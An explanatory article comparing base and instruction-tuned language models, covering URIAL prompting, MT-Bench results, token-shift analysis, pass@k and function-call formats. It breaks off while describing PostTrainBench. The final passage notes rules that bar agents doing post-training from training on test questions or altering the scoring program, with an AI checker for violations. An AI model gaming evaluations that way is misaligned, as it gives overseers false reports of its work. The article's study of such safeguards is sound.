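# Where instruction tuning remains necessary despite strong base models: coding, mathematics and interactive agents

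## What separates a base model from an instruction-tuned one?

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, by far the longest stage of building one, developers adjust the model's numerical parameters (its weights) so that it predicts each next token across a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. The result is a base model. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is a much shorter, later stage that trains the weights on pairs of an instruction and a good response. Assistants such as ChatGPT are base models that have had instruction tuning and usually several further kinds of training.

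*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, December 2023) showed that a well-chosen prompt can make a base model behave much like a tuned assistant without changing its weights. But it said tuning "may still be necessary" for coding, mathematics and interactive agents (models that work through a task in steps while a surrounding program executes their actions and returns the results). The paper supports this exception with one citation for each domain, not with an experiment. Its own evaluation found open models weak at coding and mathematics, but this was true of tuned models as well as prompted ones. The exception is therefore a claim to test, and most of the evidence on it was published after the paper.

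### How a base model responds to a request

A base model only computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next in a given text. A sampling program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A request typed into such a model is the beginning of a document, and the likely next words are the ones that would follow it on the web or in a book. Sometimes those words are an answer, since forum questions often have replies under them, but they can also be another question, since worksheets usually list one question after another.

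O'Connor (2025), in *Instructions and Alignment*, reproduces a case from early work with GPT models. The prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model produced a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on the tuned model InstructGPT, gives a coding example. GPT-3, the untuned model, was given a short Python function and asked the purpose of one list in it. It produced four multiple-choice options and chose none of them. The researchers picked that prompt to illustrate the problem, and they report that GPT-3 answered the question about half the time, so the same weights can produce either result depending on sampling.

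Base models also have difficulty stopping. A model stops when it emits a special end token. In pretraining, this token marks the boundary between two documents, and nothing ties it to the end of an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned version of the same model, answers in two sentences and stops.

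Recent base models rarely run on without stopping. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, sampled 100 responses to each of 100 prompts in four kinds of task from three base models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and their tuned counterparts. The worst case was Gemma 3 on coding prompts, where 4.3% of the base model's runs reached the 4,000-token limit without an end token. The worst figure for tuned models was 0.12%. Stopping too early was a bigger problem. Base models often gave an empty reply to coding prompts that ended with the closing marker of a code block, probably because that marker tends to end a document in the training data. The researchers had to strip the marker to make a fair comparison. When tuned models were given an unfinished sentence to continue, they sometimes commented on it or asked what the user wanted.

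A training bug at the Chinese company Baidu shows how much one token can affect a model's benchmark scores. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, continued pretraining a model and saw its score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks with strict answer formats, fall from 47.27 to 25.14. On the questions with a fixed set of possible answers, 69% of the extracted responses began with the right one, but the scorer accepted only 37% of those because the model had kept writing, often into the opening of a new web page. The training code had left the end token out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Restoring the token without changing the data raised BBH to 66.44 and the coding test HumanEval from 32.32 to 42.07, while the share of responses that began with the right answer barely moved. Other base models do not have this bug, so the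 size of the effect does not carry over to them. But it is a good reason to distrust a raw comparison between a base model and a tuned one, since the base model may lose points for failing to stop after a correct answer rather than for poor reasoning.

### Supervised fine-tuning, step by step

Instruction tuning starts with a dataset of instructions and responses. People wrote many of the early datasets by hand. According to Lambert, large datasets generated by other models now work best on most tasks, and around a million prompts are enough for an excellent starting point.

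A program then puts each pair into a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where each message begins and ends and who is speaking. The usual roles are system (background instructions from the developer), user and assistant. When someone uses the model after training, the same program formats their message and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model only has to predict the response. The markers differ between model families.

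Next comes the training itself. The model predicts each token of the formatted text, as in pretraining, and the loss is again cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next. The change lies in which tokens count. Following *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), with the notation slightly simplified, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j} m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

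Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $t_{<j}$ is the tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the weights. The mask $m_j$ is 1 if the token belongs to a response and 0 if it belongs to the prompt. If every $m_j$ is 1, this is the pretraining loss. The instruction stays in the context, so the predicted response depends on it, but the model isn't trained to write instructions.

Researchers disagree about whether this mask is best. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) also includes instruction tokens in the loss and excludes only the template markers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt and response tokens adjustable weights, arguing that full weight on responses may overfit the model to common response patterns. The mask above is the special case where prompt tokens have weight 0 and response tokens have weight 1.

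The end marker counts as part of the response. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes this convention for one standard dataset, where only the response tokens and a single end-of-text marker contribute to the update. If a base model gives that marker a probability of 0.01 after a complete answer, the loss at that position is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, while a token with a predicted probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. Training therefore strongly increases the marker's probability after a complete answer, until the model reliably ends its turn there.

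Instruction tuning changes a base model's behavior quickly. Lambert includes an exercise that fine-tunes OLMo 2 1B, a small open base model, on a dataset of human-written examples. Before training, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and emits malformed role markers. After a few hundred updates, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

### Other training stages, and learning without training

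Instruction tuning is normally only the start of post-training, which covers all training after the stages that use general text. Lambert lists two further methods. Preference tuning uses people's judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem, an automatic check such as a test suite or a known answer marks each attempt, and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed. RLVR doesn't require anyone to write solutions for the model to copy, which matters in coding and mathematics, where checking a solution is often far easier than producing one.

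Mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training and continues next-token prediction on selected data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to strengthen chosen abilities, such as mathematics and coding, while keeping general ones. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term has no widely agreed definition and reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024.

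This looseness complicates any test of the exception. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) lists instruction-formatted data among the usual ingredients of mid-training. A recent model labeled "base" may therefore have already trained on many instructions and answers, and a prompt may work on it because of that training. Lin and colleagues worked with Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which by their account had no tuning on instruction data, so a 2026 result about "base models" may concern a rather different kind of model.

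In-context learning changes no weights. The user places a few solved examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. The effect lasts only while the examples stay in the prompt, and the model has to process them with every request unless a program stores the intermediate results for a fixed prompt and reuses them.

### One request, three set-ups

A simple coding task is to write a Python function that adds 1 to every number in a list. This is a plain-English version of a HumanEval problem, and a correct solution needs one line, `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. The illustration below is pieced together from behaviour that researchers have recorded.

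Given only the bare sentence, a base model may well treat it as the first item on a problem sheet and write the second. It may also write the function and then continue with more functions. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, saw this second behaviour in Codex, a GPT model trained further on public code but not on instructions, so they cut off each output as soon as it began a new function, class or print statement. The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. If the user types the first line of the function and a short description of what it should do, the natural continuation is the function body. With the prompt in that form, a single Codex sample passed the tests for this problem with probability 0.9.

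When a prompt puts a few solved requests before the new one, all in the same layout, a base model's most likely continuation is a function, even if the request is in plain English. After the function, the most likely continuation is another request, so the surrounding program still has to cut the output there. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, prompted base models this way on short Python problems, each with three tests. The largest model, with 137 billion parameters, solved 59.6% of the problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 80 samples passed. Fine-tuning on only 374 problems added about 10 percentage points at most model sizes.

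An instruction-tuned model can be given the sentence as it is. The template wraps it, the model writes the function, perhaps with a line of explanation, and the end marker closes the turn. On a task this easy, all three set-ups can produce the same line of code. With the tuned model, the user doesn't have to supply examples and the program doesn't have to trim the output, but the model may be no better at Python. It is still unclear whether it is better on harder tasks. The 10 points that Austin and colleagues gained don't settle this, because the 374 examples could have taught the model the expected form of an answer or something about programming.

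### How researchers count successes

One way to separate ability from reliability is to let the model try more than once. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, and pass@1 is the average success of a single attempt. Drawing exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

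$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n, without replacement, are all wrong. With 10 attempts, 3 of them correct, and k = 5, it is 21/252, so the estimate for that problem is about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that calculating the estimate directly from the observed success rate is biased and gives too low a value on average. In this example the success rate is 0.3, and that method gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83.

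A model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@100 can solve problems, but not reliably. A model that fails on every one of many attempts has a deeper problem. Li and colleagues had a checkpoint that solved no AIME 2026 problem in 128 attempts, and they concluded that the cause was a lack of mathematical ability, not just bad luck in sampling. Pass@100 overstates a model's practical ability unless somebody can recognise the right attempt, which is realistic when tests exist and much less so otherwise.

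Eight benchmarks come up repeatedly in this literature:

- GSM8K consists of about 8,500 grade-school word problems with numerical answers.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- HumanEval contains 164 hand-written Python problems, each with unit tests.
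- MT-Bench poses 80 two-turn conversations on general topics, and a strong language model grades the replies.
- BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, checks tool calls, which are outputs in a set format that a program parses and executes.
- SWE-bench Verified asks for working fixes to 500 human-validated issues from 12 Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The benchmark has aged: OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it increasingly contaminated, meaning that its material has leaked into training data.
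- Terminal-Bench sets whole jobs on a computer's command line, such as compiling code or configuring a system. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks with automatic tests, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a prompt can replace a base model's first tuning is a different question from whether a general assistant needs further tuning for one domain, such as command-line work. The exception of December 2023 concerns the first question, as does most of what follows, but people often use evidence about assistants to answer it. The two are easy to confuse because "fine-tuning" covers both cases. Lambert, for example, describes instruction tuning both as the foundation for later post-training and as the first tool that people try in a new domain.

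Suppose an assistant scores poorly on Terminal-Bench and improves after training on recorded terminal sessions. That is a good reason to tune assistants for terminal work, but it doesn't show whether the base model, with a good prompt, could have matched the assistant as it was before the extra training. To test directly whether instruction tuning is necessary, an experiment has to compare a base model, given a well-designed prompt and a sensible stopping rule, with a tuned version of the same model on the same tasks.

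## How far can a prompt alone make a base model follow instructions?

With a good prompt, a base model's first reply in an ordinary conversation can be about as good as a tuned assistant's. Its replies to follow-up questions are usually worse, and with newer models the first replies tend to be worse too. The case for prompting starts with Lin and colleagues, who measured how often a tuned model picks a word that its base model would not have picked.

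### Comparing a tuned model with its base, token by token

The procedure begins with the tuned model. It receives a question and writes a complete answer by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. The researchers then go back over that answer one position at a time. At each position they give the base model the question and the answer so far, and look up where the tuned model's next token comes in the base model's own ranking. If $q$ is the question and $o_t$ is the tuned model's token at position $t$, the base rank $\eta_t$ is the rank of $o_t$ under

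$$P_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$$

A position is unshifted if $\eta_t = 1$, meaning both models prefer the same token. It is marginal if $\eta_t$ is 2 or 3, and shifted if $\eta_t$ is greater than 3, in which case the base model would be unlikely to produce the other model's preferred token.

Over 1,000 instructions, 77.7% of the tokens from the tuned version of Llama-2-7B were unshifted, meaning they were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among the base model's top three. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank", "Here" and "cannot", which open a reply, introduce a list or begin a refusal. The factual content was mostly unshifted. In an answer about the Chihuahua, for example, the base model's first choices included the breed's name and most of the details of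 its size.

The two models also differed most at the start of the answer. After about five tokens, the tuned model's chosen token had an average rank below 5 in the base model's predictions, and the two models' probabilities kept converging as the answer went on. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise reports that the mismatch between a tuned model and its base falls as the answer goes on and stays low.

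Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability comes from pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches style and format. Some of the disagreements they counted were too small to be differences in style. In an answer about Superman's creators, the tuned model called them comic book "artists and writers". After "comic book", the base model gave "writers" a probability of 58% and "artists" 13%, but either order is correct.

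### The URIAL prompt

If tuning mostly changes how an answer opens and is laid out, a prompt might be able to do the same. Even recent base models still need tuning or a prompt of this kind, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates with Ministral-3-3B-Base-2512, a small model from Mistral.

Lin and colleagues called their prompt URIAL, for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment". It begins by introducing a list of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and gives some rules about being helpful, honest and safe. Three examples follow, each with separate headings for the question and answer. In one, the user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant politely refuses. The other two are about interrogating a suspect lawfully and types of renewable energy. The researchers restyled the answers to resemble ChatGPT's, usually with a greeting, a numbered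 list and a friendly closing paragraph. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long, which adds to the running cost of each request.

A test of URIAL, a prompt that includes the same three examples every time, used 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 of them from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the safety of the other 200. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with ordinary examples, and 3.72 with the most similar examples for each question, drawn from a collection of 800,000. With URIAL it reached 4.33, just below the 4.47 of Meta's own tuned version. Stronger base models with URIAL scored higher than their tuned versions: 4.63 against 4.44 for Mistral-7B, and 4.74 against 4.67 for Llama-2-70B. Human annotators compared 100 pairs of answers for each of these two models. They called more than 70% of the pairs ties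 and preferred URIAL in about two-thirds of the rest.

These are good results for a one-page prompt, but the test favors the method. A model from the ChatGPT family rated answers that imitated ChatGPT's style, and clarity and engagement depend heavily on style. The ratings also didn't involve running any code. Such a test can't show whether the prompt made up for the missing training in coding and mathematics, where the open models were weak with or without tuning.

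Lin and colleagues advised against using URIAL as a universal replacement for model tuning, and gave coding, mathematics and interactive agents as examples in an open-ended list of exceptions. By "model tuning" they meant both supervised tuning and preference training. The three works they cite introduced WizardCoder, MAmmoTH and Lumos, each a model or family of models tuned for one of these domains.

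### A harder test with two-turn conversations

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared nine base models, prompted with URIAL, with their official tuned versions. They tested the models on MT-Bench's two-turn conversations, and GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 10. OpenAI gave the researchers access to GPT-4-Base, the untuned model behind GPT-4, which few outsiders have been able to test.

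| Model | Turn 1: base with URIAL | Turn 1: tuned | Turn 2: base with URIAL | Turn 2: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won the first turn for only two of the nine models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which were in the original study. It lost the second turn for all nine. GPT-4-Base averaged 6.50 over the two turns, against 8.99 for the tuned GPT-4. Most of the difference came from the second turn, where GPT-4-Base scored almost exactly four points lower.

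URIAL probably does poorly on second-turn replies because its examples all stop after one answer. Zhao and colleagues found that the prompt did little or nothing for these replies. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 5.68 without it and 5.55 with it. Adding URIAL to the tuned version of the model, which could already hold a conversation, lowered its second-turn score from 7.18 to 6.48. Part of the second-turn gap therefore comes from this particular prompt and isn't necessarily a limit of prompting in general.

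Adding two-turn examples to the prompt recovered some of the lost performance. Extending URIAL's own examples with a follow-up question and answer raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples under a separate label raised it to 6.71, still a full point below the tuned model. With the same additions, Mistral-7B-v0.2 improved from 5.55 to 6.31, compared with 7.21 for its tuned version. Using six extra examples instead of three didn't help either model further.

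The tuned models in this comparison are the versions their developers released, and many had preference training after supervised tuning. The gaps therefore measure the value of post-training as a whole. Isolating the effect of supervised tuning requires using the same examples for prompting and tuning, and Zhao and colleagues also ran that comparison.

### How the sampling settings affect the result

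Part of URIAL's success had little to do with its examples. A language model produces a raw score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling program turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

At temperature $T = 1$, the program samples from the model's own distribution, so it sometimes picks an improbable token. As $T$ approaches 0, it always picks the most probable token. The top-p setting removes the least probable tokens before sampling, and a repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

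URIAL's published code uses a temperature of 0 and a repetition penalty of 1.15. With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench, against 7.00 with URIAL. Without examples, the base model did much worse at higher temperatures. URIAL made it less sensitive to the settings, though its answers still deteriorated at a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit. The tuned model scored about the same at every setting. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tuning reshapes the whole distribution, so even a fairly random draw from it gives good text. The token-shift analysis can easily miss this effect because it covers only the tuned model's top choice and where that token ranks under the base model.

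The examples in the prompt still matter. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's across 805 instructions. The same base model won 2.9% of these comparisons without examples and 12.0% with one.

### What the model takes from the examples

Zhao and colleagues took the prompt apart to see which pieces mattered. Removing the rules about helpfulness and honesty made no clear difference. They then altered the examples and measured Mistral-7B-v0.2's first-turn score:

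- With the three correct examples, it scored 6.99.
- With the answers but not the questions, it scored 6.94.
- With no examples, it scored 6.52.
- With the questions but not the answers, it scored 5.90.
- With each answer moved to a different question in the prompt, it scored 5.04.
- With random answers to unrelated kinds of question, it scored 4.13.

Earlier research on classification tasks found that random labels in the examples do little harm. In instruction following, however, wrong answers were worse than no answers. With three examples, the model seems mostly to pick up what an answer looks like, since the answers alone worked almost as well as instructions paired with answers. Correct pairing mattered more with a longer prompt. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 with six correct examples but 2.13 when the researchers shifted the answers by one place, so that each followed the wrong instruction.

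The researchers added more examples to the prompt from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 instructions and answers generated with GPT-4 Turbo. First-turn scores rose with 3, 10 and 20 examples and then levelled off, with no clear benefit beyond 30, although Llama-3.1-8B had room for 250. Second-turn scores fell as the number of single-turn examples rose. In translation and summarization, by contrast, other researchers have found that hundreds of examples can keep helping. A model can learn something about the language pair from a translation example, but it may learn little about answering one question from a helpful reply to another.

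Choosing the examples carefully worked better than adding more. The researchers tried each of 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth example in URIAL, kept the highest-scoring one, and repeated the search for a fifth and sixth. The fourth example raised Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61, and all three raised it to 7.81, about two-thirds of the way to the tuned model's 8.27. Because the search used MT-Bench questions, part of this gain may be specific to that test. On AlpacaEval, the same additions helped Llama-3.1-8B but gave mixed results for Mistral.

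The best examples also differed between base models. Examples selected for Mistral-7B-v0.2 sometimes helped and sometimes hurt when used with other models. URIAL's original examples date from the Llama 2 period, so its poor results on later models may partly reflect a badly matched prompt. The scores in the table above are therefore best read as a lower bound on what prompting can do.

### Prompting and tuning on the same data

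Zhao and colleagues compared putting SkillMix examples in a base model's prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same examples. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods had nearly identical first-turn scores with up to 50 examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting's best result. A prompt is therefore a serious alternative to fine-tuning for someone who has only a few dozen good examples and single questions to answer.

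Tuning on more data improved second-turn scores, even though every SkillMix example has only one turn. Prompting made those scores worse. Tuning had somehow taught the models a way of answering that carried over to conversations unlike the training data, while the prompted models followed the pattern in their prompts more closely.

In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Llama3-8B sort pairs of whole numbers into two classes with meaningless names. Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples reached similar accuracy on new pairs. But when the examples in the prompt strictly alternated between the classes, the model continued the alternation regardless of the numbers. Sorting numbers is much simpler than holding a conversation, but the experiment shows that two methods with equal accuracy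 on one test can generalize differently.

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) examined whether tuned models can solve tasks that are beyond their base models. They tuned 90 models from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, typically on 20,000 examples from a mixture of 37 language tasks. They then tested the tuned models without examples in the prompt and the base models with them. Tasks that were hard for the prompted base model tended to be hard for the tuned one, with a significant rank correlation. They conclude that pretraining sets a limit for both, and that tuning extends what the base model can do, depending on the tasks in the tuning data.

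Their Llama-2-13B results fit this well on tasks outside the tuning mixture. On a logical deduction test with a 20% chance level, the prompted base model scored 28.7% and the tuned model 26.6%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model scored 0.7% with no examples, 58.2% with examples and 51.0% after tuning. The paper lists a 25% chance level for GSM8K, which suggests a multiple-choice version rather than the usual open-ended one, so these scores shouldn't be compared with other GSM8K results. Still, the base model's near-zero score clearly did not reflect its mathematical ability, because a few examples raised it above the tuned model.

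The tuned model can, however, score far higher than the base model on tasks that were in the tuning mixture. One such task is SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With examples, the base model scored 37.0%, barely above chance, while the tuned model scored 80.7%. A correlation across tasks doesn't rule out gains this large, because it only means that the order of difficulty stays roughly the same. Large gains on tuned tasks matter a great deal for coding and mathematics, since developers who want a good coding model put a lot of code in the tuning data. The study had no coding or agent tasks, and GSM8K was its only mathematics task.

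*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* goes further, arguing that instruction tuning adds no knowledge or skills at all. With LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, the model learned little more than how to begin a response and which style words to use. Training all the weights degraded the model's knowledge. The SNLI result is hard to reconcile with this as a general rule, unless the base model already had the skill and the prompt failed to bring it out. That explanation is difficult to refute, but it would still mean that the prompt was not enough in practice.

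### Coding, mathematics and reasoning scores

MT-Bench has ten conversations in each of eight categories, and Zhao and colleagues give a score for each category, averaged over both turns. Each cell in the table shows the score for the base model with URIAL first and the tuned model second. The bottom row is calculated from Zhao and colleagues' figures for all nine pairs.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Reasoning | Writing |
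|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 4.15 / 3.75 | 3.60 / 4.10 | 6.10 / 5.95 | 9.50 / 9.50 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 3.80 / 5.45 | 3.35 / 3.40 | 4.50 / 6.50 | 7.98 / 9.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.35 / 6.40 | 3.25 / 6.50 | 3.95 / 5.70 | 7.60 / 9.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.35 / 7.85 | 3.80 / 7.35 | 4.95 / 6.25 | 8.10 / 9.80 |
| GPT-4 | 5.55 / 8.55 | 5.98 / 6.80 | 6.90 / 9.00 | 6.10 / 9.65 |
| Average advantage of tuning | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

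No prompted base model reached 6 in coding or mathematics, so both were weak areas in absolute terms. But on average, tuning didn't help more there than elsewhere, which is evidence against treating them as special cases where prompting breaks down. Tuning's average advantage was slightly larger in writing, and GPT-4's widest gap was in the humanities, where the base model scored 5.93 and the tuned model 9.95.

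The Llama 3 models are the best evidence that tuning helps more with coding and mathematics than with writing. Tuning added 3.5 points to Llama-3-70B's coding score and slightly more to its mathematics score, compared with 1.7 points for writing. With Llama-2-70B, however, the prompted base model was better at coding than the tuned one. The difference between the two generations could come from the amount or the content of the tuning, and we can't tell which from these scores.

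There are other reasons not to rely heavily on the category scores. Each is based on only ten conversations, and GPT-4 graded the answers without running the programs. The averages also include the second turn, so a base model that lost track of the conversation in a follow-up question about code lost coding points for it. The version of URIAL that Zhao and colleagues print includes a school arithmetic problem but no code. Tests that execute programs or check final answers are a much better measure, although their strict output formats create another problem.

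### Why high token agreement can mislead

Base and tuned models agree on most tokens in the token-shift analysis, but a base model can still be worse at coding and mathematics. The share of tokens on which two models agree is an average, and a single wrong token can make a program or a proof fail. The one-line solution `return [i + 1 for i in l]` has about ten tokens. A model that writes 2 instead of 1 gets about 90% of them right and fails every test. In a friendly letter, the same rate of disagreement might change only a few adjectives.

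Small differences also add up over a long answer. Suppose that at each of $n$ positions a model has a probability $\varepsilon$ of choosing a token that ruins the answer, that these choices are independent, and that it never recovers from a mistake. The probability of a correct answer is then

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

For a solution of 200 tokens, the formula gives 82% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1% and 37% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5%. The two error rates differ by less than half a percentage point, which would be too small to notice next to the 8% of tokens that shift in ordinary conversation. The formula is only an illustration, because real models sometimes detect their mistakes and most problems have many correct solutions.

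The analysis is also limited because it gives the base model the tuned model's answer up to each position, so the base model never has to continue from its own mistakes. If the tuned model has already chosen a sound approach to a mathematics problem, the base model may easily predict each following step. Agreement will then be high, even though the base model might have chosen a different approach in the first line on its own.

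*Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a base model with a reference model on mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. The two models had the same top token at 93.11% of positions on the easiest problems and 90.79% on the hardest. The base model's top token was among the reference model's top three at least 97.78% of the time. Because agreement changes so little with difficulty, it is a poor guide to how many problems a model will solve.

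Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, tested directly how much a few tokens can matter. They let Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small base model, write its own solutions to mathematics problems. At each step they compared its predictions with those of Qwen3-8B, a larger model trained to reason at length. They measured disagreement by the cross-entropy

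$$s_t = -\sum_{y} p_b(y \mid x_t) \log p_r(y \mid x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the text so far, $p_b$ is the base model's distribution and $p_r$ the reasoning model's. The score is high when the base model favours tokens that the reasoning model considers unlikely. Wherever it rose above a set threshold and well above its recent average, the reasoning model supplied the next token, and the base model then carried on.

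The base model alone averaged 13.0% accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Replacing about 4% of its tokens raised this to 29.1%, and replacing about 13% raised it to 52.4%. The post-trained version of the same small model scored 43.4%. The choice of tokens mattered a lot, since replacing 25% of them at random gave only 26.4%. About a third of the replacements that the researchers could classify were words related to planning, compared with 2% of the base model's text overall.

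These results can support either side of the argument about superficial alignment. The small model wrote most of each successful solution, including much of the routine arithmetic, so pretraining had clearly taught it a good deal. But the missing tokens contributed far more to its success than their number suggests. Because those tokens came from a model with over ten times as many parameters, the experiment doesn't establish that the small model already had the missing ability in hidden form.

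Some of the replaced tokens would have looked merely stylistic in a conversation. In one example, the base model misread a word problem about football goals and got stuck in a loop. The corrected solution contained words such as "Hmm", "But" and "Wait", which introduced a second look at the ambiguous sentence. Lin and colleagues had classed "However" and similar words as stylistic, which is reasonable for chat replies, but in a mathematical solution such words can begin the check that catches an error.

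Both studies found that disagreement is concentrated near the start of an answer. In a chat reply, the first tokens are often a greeting or the start of a list, which a fixed prompt can easily supply. In a mathematics solution, the first tokens often commit the model to an approach, and the right approach depends on the problem. A fixed set of examples may encourage a model to plan, but it can't contain the plan for a new problem.

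The kind of training also matters. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeats the token-shift analysis on reasoning and mathematics tests, after supervised tuning and after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO shifted far fewer tokens than supervised tuning, and the tokens it shifted were mostly words used in computation and reasoning. Its changes therefore fell mainly on the steps of the solution, although on the superficial reading the method that changes fewer tokens should be the more cosmetic one.

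## Why are exact output formats hard to obtain by prompting?

Software has to parse the output, so one wrong token can make a function call fail, just as it can break a program. A base model can therefore interpret a request correctly and still score zero. Examples in the prompt make the correct format more likely, but they don't rule out incorrect ones.

### What a function call has to contain

Developers describe each available function to the model by its name, purpose and arguments. To call one, the model typically writes an opening marker, the function's name, the arguments in JSON (a text format that pairs names with values inside curly brackets) and a closing marker. The call runs only if the name exactly matches an existing function, each required argument is present with the right type, the JSON is valid, and there is no stray text where the parser doesn't allow it. The model also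 has to stop after the call, because the function's real result comes next and a base model that keeps writing may invent one.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) checks function calls by turning them into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code. This check allows differences in spacing but rejects a wrong name or value.

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, which covers the simplest part of the benchmark, includes a sample item about a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The user asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model can call `calc_binomial_probability`, which takes two integers, `n` and `k`, and a decimal, `p`. The correct arguments are `{"n": 20, "k": 5, "p": 0.6}`, and the answer is about 0.0013.

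Suppose the model picks this function but writes `{"n": 20, "k": 5, "p": "60%"}`. Anyone can see what it means, and the JSON is valid. But the quotation marks make `"60%"` a piece of text, and the function needs a number, so the call fails. There are several other ways to get this call wrong:

- With `"p": 60`, the type is acceptable and the function may run, but the result is nonsense.
- With 5 and 20 the wrong way round, the function works out the chance of 20 sixes in five rolls.
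- If the model writes the correct call and then makes up another question with its own call, the program may reject the whole output or run a function that nobody asked for.

The quoted percentage and the extra call are errors of form. A type check won't catch the value 60 or the swapped numbers, because those are errors of content.

### PostTrainBench: prompting, short tuning and full tuning

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, tested whether AI agents can carry out post-training by themselves. As a baseline, they also measured how well base models do with a prompt alone. Their March 2026 results cover four base models with roughly 1.7 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B.

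Each agent received one of these models, one of seven benchmarks, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a processor commonly used to train AI models. It had to find its own data and write the training code. The rules barred it from training on the test questions, altering the scoring program or starting from any other model. Another AI system checked for violations, and any run with one received the untrained model's score. The strongest agents attempted each of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark three times.

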